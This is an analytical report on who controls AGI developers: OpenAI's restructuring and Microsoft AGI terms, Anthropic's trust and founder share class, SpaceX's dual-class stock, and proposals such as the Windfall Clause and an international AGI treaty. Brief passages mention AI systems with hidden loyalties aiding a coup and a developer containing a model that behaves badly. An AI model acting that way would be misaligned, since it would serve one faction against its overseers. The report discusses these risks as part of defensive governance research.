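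Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that pressed California to intervene, also object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received a fair price for what it gave up. The state approved the restructuring on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine charity, and the attorney general's office told the coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI. The state's conditions are probably the strongest outside check on the new structure. The attorneys general had already changed the outcome once, when OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control.

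### The AGI terms with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In effect, this was a sunset clause for an investor's power, triggered by an event. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through several renegotiations.

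| Terms | What AGI would end | Who or what would settle whether AGI had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights to later technology | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | The same | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Exclusive rights, research rights and shared revenue | An expert panel, after OpenAI declared AGI |
| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody |

The 2023 test became public only in December 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported it. The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive in profits. Under this test, Microsoft would have kept its rights until those investors could expect their full return, even if OpenAI had already built a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI. This could have happened if, for example, OpenAI charged too little to earn such profits.

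The October 2025 terms replaced the profit test with an independent panel. This was an improvement, because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and free itself from Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. But the same deal made it less important whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then, while its licence for models and products would run until 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI. The panel's decision still mattered for payments, because OpenAI agreed to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

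In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the last of the AGI conditions with dates. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap on the total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

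Only OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree to the new terms. OpenAI defends them as simpler and more predictable, and they let it sell its products through any cloud provider. A fixed date is also easier to enforce than an event, since the two companies could dispute for years whether the event had happened. Sunset clauses with fixed dates have likewise worked better than other kinds.

But the 2019 terms were supposed to keep AGI out of an investor's hands whenever it arrived, while the new terms do so only if it arrives after 2032. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. If AGI follows soon afterwards, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for several years.

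### The Musk trial and the planned listing

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the Foundation's control and the new company in place. Enforcing OpenAI's promises about power remains mostly up to the Foundation and the attorneys general, since neither the public nor a rival AI developer has an obvious way to enforce the Charter.

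Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It said in a statement in Fortune (2026) that it had not decided when to list, partly because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published their case for distributing power widely. They want every person on Earth to have a "personal AGI", and support an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary.

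However, access to AGI is different from control over it. A billion people could use a system every day while one company decided what it would do for them, what it would cost and when to switch it off. An international organisation with the power to slow development would limit OpenAI, but governments would have to create it, and Altman and Pachocki do not commit OpenAI to handing over any particular power in the meantime.

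In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and mentioned the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after demand for a larger round at a higher price fell short.

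Selling $20 billion of new shares at that valuation would give the buyers about 1.6% of the company and reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to roughly 25.6%. As long as the Class N share stays as it is, neither the sale nor a listing would change who elects the board. Even if public investors bought every ordinary share, including the Foundation's, they could not choose the directors. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain this clearly before it lists, because investors might lose money when the mission conflicts with profit. A listing would bring in many more shareholders with a reason to want the Foundation's powers reduced.

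## Founder control at Anthropic and SpaceX

In 2023, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, created an outside body and promised that its power over the board would grow in stages until it chose most of the directors. They set no end date for their own power. Three years later, shortly before the company listed, they also gave themselves a majority of the shareholder votes.

### A trust whose power was to grow

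The outside body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns a special share, Class T, which pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove some directors. Under the plan announced in September 2023, the trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. The steps depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the trust was to have its majority within four years regardless.

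Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to weigh its public purpose. That duty may have little effect if the people who elect the directors care only about the share price. The trust was meant to solve this by having trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of the board.

Anthropic's timetable gave the trust its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. The trustees were much slower to fill them.

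| Trust's seat | When the trust could fill it | First director |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 |
| Fourth, on a larger board | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 |

The trust's directors first outnumbered the others in April 2026, about 17 months after the trust could have had a majority but still within the four-year limit. There is no sign that the founders withheld a seat, and the trustees apparently took a long time to choose directors.

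The majority ended after about a month, when Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found his seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and an investors' representative. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the founders' side could have won an evenly split vote because one of the trust's seats was empty.

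### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not announce the percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' promises, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, since outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could override it.

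Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, replied that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. This answers the worry about those two companies, but excluding their shares makes a supermajority easier for everyone else to reach. If 28% of the shares have no votes, for example, an 80% supermajority requires voting shares equal to only 57.6% of all shares.

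The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 seems more protective, and loops found nothing in it that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Any other way to dismantle the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited which directors the trust could choose.

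The listing changed the balance of power again. The trust is supposed to oversee the founders and employees, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule it. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters.

The employees might refuse, since many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the staff took his side. Anthropic's staff would also own shares that might lose value in a long fight between the trust and the founders.

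### One share with half the votes

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company wanted to give them extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

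Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
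| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |

General votes are those on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of them. If there are *A* votes in Class A, the Class F share has

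(50.1/49.9) × A ≈ 1.004A

votes. Each billion new Class A shares therefore adds about 1.004 billion votes to the founders' one share. New stock cannot dilute the founders' power as it would with ordinary supervoting shares.

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how to vote it, so any four of the seven are enough, as the journalist Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class A shareholders would then decide the outcome.

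The founders can keep these votes while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for the public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with 2%. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and have just over half of the general votes.

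Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to small stakes is especially strong here. Founders with 0.2% of the equity would bear only $200,000 of a $100 million loss. But a small stake is useful at a company that may have to give up revenue for safety, because founders who have given away their shares lose little when it does. They have less reason to chase profit, and also less reason to avoid waste. The size of their stake doesn't affect whether they want to keep power for its own sake.

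### What would end the founders' votes

The founders' votes have no fixed end date. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share goes away once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, which would require five to leave.

That could take a long time. Suppose each founder leaves independently at a constant rate λ per year. The average wait until the fifth departure is

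(1/λ)(1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 1.09/λ.

At a rate of 5% a year, this is about 22 years, and at 10% it is about 11. If the share ended when the first founder left, the average wait at 5% would be less than three years. Assuming that founders leave independently is crude, since a quarrel could drive out several at once. All seven were still at Anthropic when it listed, nearly six years after it began, so a low rate seems more realistic.

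Control could also become more concentrated before it ended. Four of the seven members must agree on how to vote the share, but if only three founders remained and nobody had filled the vacancies, two would be enough. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the prospectus lets each founder name a ranked list of successors and keep the names confidential. If successors counted towards the minimum of three, the Class F share might outlast all of the founders. Lichtenberg's description suggests that only the original seven count, in which case a successor could help decide how to vote the share but could not prevent it from ending.

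As with other clauses that depend on a founder's departure, the people who would lose power largely decide when that departure happens. A founder who is tired of the job but wants the group to keep control has a reason to stay in the LLC, if its rules allow it.

The founders would find it harder to change the clause than to wait it out. They have enough general votes to pass a charter amendment on their own, but the board must propose it first. If all seven seats were filled and the board voted by simple majority, the founders would need the vote of at least one director chosen by the trust. Jeff Green faced no comparable obstacle at The Trade Desk, where no outside body chose most of the directors.

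This protection holds only while all of the trust's seats are filled, because with one empty the board could again divide three against three. Directors appointed by the trust could presumably also serve on the kind of committee whose approval protects an extension under Delaware's 2025 law.

### Whether control would pass to the trust

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He is right that there is no time limit, since only founders' departures can end the Class F share. But the voting rules alone don't fully support his prediction that the founders will largely run the company, because the trust already has the right to elect most of the board.

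Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes the arrangement in the final prospectus of November. The founders decide the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, but one of those needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three by itself, one short of a majority. The October prospectus was less precise on its cover, where Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" had the authority to elect these directors.

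A merger or a charter amendment normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the trust's directors can each block one that the other wants. The board can dismiss the chief executive without a shareholder vote. In practice, though, the founders have a large advantage, because they manage the company every day and know far more about it than four part-time directors. If the founders can also overrule the trust with the employees' help, the trust's directors would have to think hard before dismissing a founder.

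The second half of Mowshowitz's forecast needs more qualification. When the Class F share goes away, its votes disappear rather than moving to the trust, so the Class A shareholders go from 49.9% of the general votes to all of them. Public investors would then fill the three seats that the founders used to fill, and the trust would keep its four.

They could not do so all at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. If each group contained one of the three seats, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to fill them, and would still have only a minority on the board. Most large American companies have given up staggered boards like this because such boards make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long worried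 about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, so it may see the delay as an advantage.

The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, mainly because no other holder would have a comparable block of votes. The trust itself has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after telling the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. So if control passed from the founders to the trust, it would go to a small group that selects its own members without a vote by shareholders or the public.

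Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. In October its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, had left in 2024. Experience in government and finance may well help the trustees stand up to a trillion-dollar company, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

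### Anthropic's case for founder control

Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its argument resembles Page's in 2004, but is about safety instead of long-term investment. The argument is that a company that may need to delay a profitable model should not answer to shareholders who would punish it for doing so. The trust alone gives only partial protection, because shareholders also vote on mergers and on proposals from other investors.

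Another argument is that the Class F share protects the trust. Before the listing, Anthropic's voting shareholders were a fairly small group. Afterwards anyone could buy Class A shares, and investors who disliked the trust might in time have gathered enough votes to weaken it. As long as the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, nobody can win such a vote against them. But the trust depends more on the founders' goodwill than it did under the 2023 plan.

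The founders gained a majority of the general votes in the same year that the trust gained a majority of the board. Someone who read the announcement in 2023 would have expected the founders' power to decline as the trust's grew. But this did not break a commitment, because the trust formally received the majority it was promised, and the plan did not promise that the founders would never take extra votes.

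Investors' objections are more familiar. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote. Wise complains that these shareholders must simply trust the founders' stewardship. The company also decided who counted as a founder. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in the Founder LLC.

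None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and they rose on their first day of trading. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought additional shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google, which together owned about 28% of the company after the listing, hold non-voting stock. Investors may have thought founder control was good for Anthropic, or disliked it but wanted the shares anyway.

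### SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX listed in June with a more conventional dual-class structure, which gives Musk far more power than any single founder has at Anthropic. Before the listing, he owned 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that the company expected him to have more than 82% of the votes after the listing.

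The Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, whatever the overall vote (Fortune, 2026). This makes Musk's position much safer than it looks from the percentages. His holdings imply that there were about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares, and other people owned only 5.5 of those 86. If they kept them, Musk could sell down to about 3% of the two classes combined and still outvote them within Class B, which would let him choose most of the directors. He would need about 11.5% to keep a majority of all votes.

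Only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman or remove him from the board. Fortune (2026) reports that pension fund officials wrote to the company that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk would have to vote against himself for him to be removed. In most dual-class companies, the board can formally dismiss the chief executive. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* describes SpaceX's rule as apparently removing that possibility.

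| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the general vote | Any four of seven founders | Musk |
| Share of general votes | 50.1% | More than 82% after the listing |
| Who elects most of the board | The trust, with an extra approval for one seat | Class B shareholders, mainly Musk |
| What ends the extra votes | Fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days | Transfer of the Class B shares |
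| Fixed end date | None | None |

Musk has explained why he wants control, though he and SpaceX did not answer Reuters' questions about the rules on his removal. In 2013 he told employees that SpaceX should not go public until it could reliably reach Mars, because swings in the share price would distract them from a goal that might take decades. In 2024 he said he was uncomfortable building up AI and robotics at Tesla without about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". SpaceX's charter gives him enough control that he can't be overturned there.

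SpaceX has also made no promise like Musk's at OpenAI in 2017, when he said that his initial control would "change quickly". He can therefore keep control of SpaceX for as long as he likes without breaking his word. An investor who bought the shares in June knew, or could have known, that nothing would end Musk's extra votes while he kept the shares that carry them.

Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that the Class B rights had no time limit and would end only on transfer (CII, 2026). It called a perpetual structure the kind its members find most problematic. Under CII's seven-year standard, the Class B shares would convert by June 2033 unless each class voted to extend the structure. Class A shareholders could then refuse to give Musk more time, since he held only about an eighth of the Class A shares before the listing.

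## Proposals that AGI developers commit in advance to share power

Researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways for AGI developers to commit in advance to sharing the income from AGI or control over it. Most would share income, but few would share control, meaning the power to decide how a developer builds and uses AGI. Even fewer specify when control would change hands.

### The Windfall Clause

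O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract under which an AI company would give away part of its profits if they became enormous. They measured profits before income tax, as a percentage of everything the world economy produces in a year. Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profits as a percentage of world output | Part of the profits in that bracket the company gives away |
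|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would owe (0.9 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.20) = 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

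They also calculated that a company making $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion for that year. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated that if a company had a 1% chance of reaching those profits and then owing the same sum every year forever, the promise would have an expected cost at signing of about $649 million in present value. This low figure helps to make the clause lawful, because American courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they agreed to it. The clause is also an extreme case of time inconsistency, because a company that takes on an expected cost of $649 million will, if it succeeds, owe about 750 times as much every year.

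The money would go to distributors, organisations that would spend it for the public good and could sue if the company did not pay. Control of the company would not change, even in a version where it pays in shares instead of cash, because those shares would have no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they address who should benefit from advanced AI and largely leave aside who should control it.

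*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a windfall clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and concentrate power more than ordinary corporate governance would. The argument has some merit, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest persuading companies to sign by letting them influence how distributors spend the money. Managers would then have a say over billions that would otherwise have gone to shareholders.

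### Public stakes in AI companies

Proposals to give the American public shares in AI companies won support on both the left and the right in 2026. OpenAI proposed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to a fund that would share the returns with citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman suggested 5% from each of the leading companies. President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic stayed out of the plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, describes a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand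 over half of their stock.

A public fund could own half of a company's stock and still have few votes. Before its listing, SpaceX had about 86 ten-vote shares for every 100 ordinary ones. If it had doubled its total number of shares and given all the new ones, with one vote each, to a public fund, the fund would have owned half of the company but had 16% of the votes, while Musk would have kept about 71%. At OpenAI, the fund could not elect any directors, because the Foundation elects them through its special share.

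O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which a public fund buys shares in AI companies and gives people votes that they cannot sell. A large enough stake would be extremely expensive. Boards can also resist with a "poison pill", which makes it ruinous for an unwelcome buyer to own more than a set share of the company, often 10% to 15%. O'Keefe and colleagues think the plan would be impossible at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because of the company's structure.

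*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which private companies develop AGI within rules set by governments, and investors around the world can buy shares. One reader objected that this would legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors. According to another reply, the plan's success would depend on massively diluting or redistributing existing holdings so that the votes did not stay with a few early shareholders.

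### A treaty with interim terms

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has the most detailed proposal for sharing control. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that the United States might accept less influence over AGI later in return for a great deal early on, as it did with satellites. MacAskill then drafted a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

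Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training the most advanced models themselves, and later members and investors could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

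The requirement for six founders matters because the United States could otherwise reach two thirds of the votes by itself. Votes follow equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes. The United States would therefore have 52 of 67 votes (78%) if only the founders voted, and 67.5% if the countries with the reserved 10% also voted. The draft treaty text includes only the two-thirds requirement and omits the founders' separate agreement. It would need either to restore that condition or to fix the American share of the votes at 52%.

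These terms would be temporary, and members would make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. To stop the United States from seizing the project in the meantime, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and unlocking the weights would take six of the nine founders.

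### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on what a few people could do before a handover than on the handover itself. A leader who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who may refuse. AI systems that do the same work might obey one person or have hidden loyalties.

Under one set of proposals, developers would write rules that forbid their AI systems to help with a coup, and would let independent experts search those systems for hidden loyalties. Security would be strong enough to stop even the company's senior executives from getting a version without these limits. Developers would also share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments would enforce these measures through regulation and the terms on which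 they buy AI.

| Proposal | Who promises what | Trigger | Recipient | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A developer, part of its profits | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Distributors | Courts, if a distributor sues |
| Public wealth fund | A developer, a few percent of its equity | None, since it donates the shares at the start | Citizens, through the fund | Courts, once the fund owns the shares |
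| Forethought's treaty | Member governments, to replace the interim terms | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | All members | Other founders, through votes, kill switches and split weights |
| Coup safeguards | A developer, limits on its own use of AI and wider access | None, since they apply from the start | Several independent groups | Governments |

### When keeping the promise stops paying

A developer has reason to keep a promise to give up control only while it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by staying in control. Some developers would keep the promise even if breaking it would benefit them, but outsiders cannot reliably identify them in advance.

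Suppose the gain from keeping control starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the loss from breaking the promise stays at 20. The promise holds in year 4, when the gain is 16, and fails in year 5, when it is 32. The value of controlling an ordinary company grows much more slowly. In the earlier example of such a company, the founder's gain from keeping control grew about tenfold in 20 years, or roughly 12.5% a year. At that rate, a gain starting at 1 would stay below 20 for about 25 years, and the promise would hold for that long.

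Let *C* be the cost of breaking the promise and *q* the chance that a refusal to hand over control succeeds. If the developer bears the cost whether or not the refusal succeeds, it keeps the promise as long as

q × 2ᵗ < C, or t < log₂(C/q).

| Change to the promise | Last year in which the developer would keep it |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Cost of 40 | 5 |
| Cost of 200 | 7 |
| Outside veto that defeats three refusals in four | 6 |
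| Transfer in four equal stages, one a year | 6, for the last stage |
| Cost that also doubles every year | No limit |

Making the penalty for breaking the promise ten times larger keeps it an effective deterrent for only three more years. A penalty that grows with the gain from keeping power works much better. For instance, a developer could pledge shares that it would forfeit if it broke the promise, since their value would rise with the company's. But this fails if AGI makes control worth far more than the shares. It is simpler to set an earlier date for giving up power, when a modest penalty is still enough.

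Staged transfer works by reducing how much control the developer has left to keep. If the developer hands over a quarter of its control each year from year 3 to year 6, it would gain 8 by stopping in year 3, 12 in year 4, and 16 in year 5 or 6. The gain never reaches 20, whereas the developer would gain 64 by refusing a single handover in year 6.

This arithmetic assumes that a quarter of the control is a quarter of the power, which is rarely true of a board. Suppose a developer controls all seven seats on its board and promises to give up one a year, starting in year 2. It would lose its majority with the fourth seat, in year 5, when the gain is 32, so the promise fails at that step. Starting a year earlier moves the step to year 4, when the gain is 16. Once the others have a majority, they can enforce the rest of the timetable. A developer could also transfer separate powers one at a time,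 such as a veto over releasing new models and then the right to dismiss the chief executive.

Lawyers call it efficient breach when a party breaks a contract because paying damages is cheaper than keeping it. John Bridge's *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* applies the idea to the Windfall Clause under English law. A developer that breaks the contract pays only if it loses in court, and then probably no more than it already owed. If it owes $488 billion and has an 80% chance of losing, its expected damages are about $390 billion. Breaking the contract is then cheaper unless legal fees, lost customers and other costs exceed the $98 billion difference.

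### Has AGI been reached?

The Windfall Clause has the clearest trigger because profits are easier to measure than intelligence. But a developer could become very powerful long before it makes large profits, especially if it spends its revenue on more computing power or keeps its best systems for its own use. OpenAI's 2023 agreement to define AGI by a certain amount of profit had the same weakness.

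Forethought's draft would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived, but it does not specify who would appoint the members. Bridge expects that if experts were to judge a dispute over the Windfall Clause, the developer would insist on sceptics. A government that wanted to prolong the interim terms would have the same motive to want sceptics on Forethought's committee. The draft's threshold for AGI is also high, since the system would have to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A system that fell short of this threshold might still give its owner decisive power.

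The 2045 deadline limits how long a dispute over the definition of AGI could delay permanent terms. If the committee recognised AGI in 2030, members would have to agree on those terms by 2035, so a dispute could add at most ten years. But if the gain from control doubles every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A much earlier final date would leave less to gain from arguing about the definition.

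### Who decides on an extension

The second extension at The Trade Desk passed with the founder's own votes, so a promise to share control needs a rule that bars the developer from voting on any delay. A contract such as the Windfall Clause has an advantage because the developer cannot change it without the distributors' consent, but the distributors might agree to changes too readily if they owed their positions to the developer.

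With 52% of the votes, the United States could not by itself pass an amendment extending the interim treaty, but it could probably get the same result by refusing to agree to any other arrangement. Any permanent arrangement would presumably count as a major decision, which a country with more than a third of the votes can block. The draft sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it, so the interim terms might continue, as Intelsat's did.

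The treaty could fix this by setting a default, for example that the American share falls to 40% on the deadline unless members have agreed otherwise. The United States would then need the other members' consent to keep its majority, which under the current draft it can keep by refusing to agree to a change. A company's charter could likewise transfer board seats automatically and require an outside body's approval to stop the transfer.

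### Ways round the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might avoid paying. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should count the profits of the whole group. It might sell its most valuable AI to a company that had not signed. They think this would rarely make sense, because the sale price would count as profit and the seller's shareholders would lose money if the AI sold for less than it was worth.

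That answer is weaker if the sale comes early. With world output at $100 trillion, a company without other profits could sell an unfinished system for $100 billion without owing anything. The seller's shareholders would lose if the system was worth more, but founders who owned a larger part of the buyer than of the seller could still gain. Bridge warns that an English court would not undo such a sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The distributors could claim only damages, and a judge might dismiss the prospect of enormous profits as speculation.

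Shares of control are at least as easy to bypass. A promise about board seats means little if the founders can move the staff and the model weights to a new company with a different board. Forethought's draft avoids much of this problem by regulating large training runs, whichever company does them and however its shares are divided. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval. The project could change that threshold, and would have to lower it if better methods let developers build equally powerful systems with less computing.

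### Whether the enforcer stays strong

A company that owed large sums under the Windfall Clause would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributors' lawyers, and giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court. But they concede that one contract cannot guarantee the rule of law.

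State attorneys general have some independent power today. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from OpenAI when it restructured. One requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. Unlike a shareholder, an attorney general does not lose influence when a company issues new stock. A state government could still struggle to supervise a developer whose AI was far better than the state's.

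The kill switches and split weights in Forethought's plan are meant for that situation, since they do not depend on a court. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, which might be able to disable the switches there. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but a model needs usable weights while it is running. Forethought's 2025 report left open whether anyone could enforce an agreement after one member had gained a decisive advantage.

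The other founders' bargaining power could also weaken. The United States now depends on foreign companies for advanced chips and the machines that make them. MacAskill and Hadshar note that this could change once the country has its own chip industry or owns enough chips to build AGI. A promise that relies on the allies' control of chips would therefore have to take effect before then.

### Whether the recipients can use the power

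Recipients can also fail to use the power they receive. Anthropic's trustees took about 17 months to appoint a board majority after gaining the right to do so, which would be a very long delay during rapid AI progress. A body meant to take over decisions about AGI needs staff, technical knowledge and its own computing power well before the handover date.

If developers shared capabilities, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, overseers could use equally capable AI and would have a better chance of checking what developers tell them. Starting small would also help. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket partly so that companies would get used to paying before the sums became large. A new oversight body could get practice in the same way. It might begin with a veto over one kind of release, which would show whether it can reach decisions in time.

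Public ownership does little to share power over an AGI developer unless it comes with votes and someone to cast them, because a dividend does not enable anyone to stop a dangerous model. Government stakes may still have civic benefits, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook them.

### The case against early handover

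A transfer date set years ahead may fall at a dangerous moment. The developer might be containing a system that has begun to behave badly, and a change of leadership could delay that work by days it can't spare. The obvious remedy is to let an outside body postpone the transfer briefly, on terms written in advance like those Berger and colleagues proposed for company charters.

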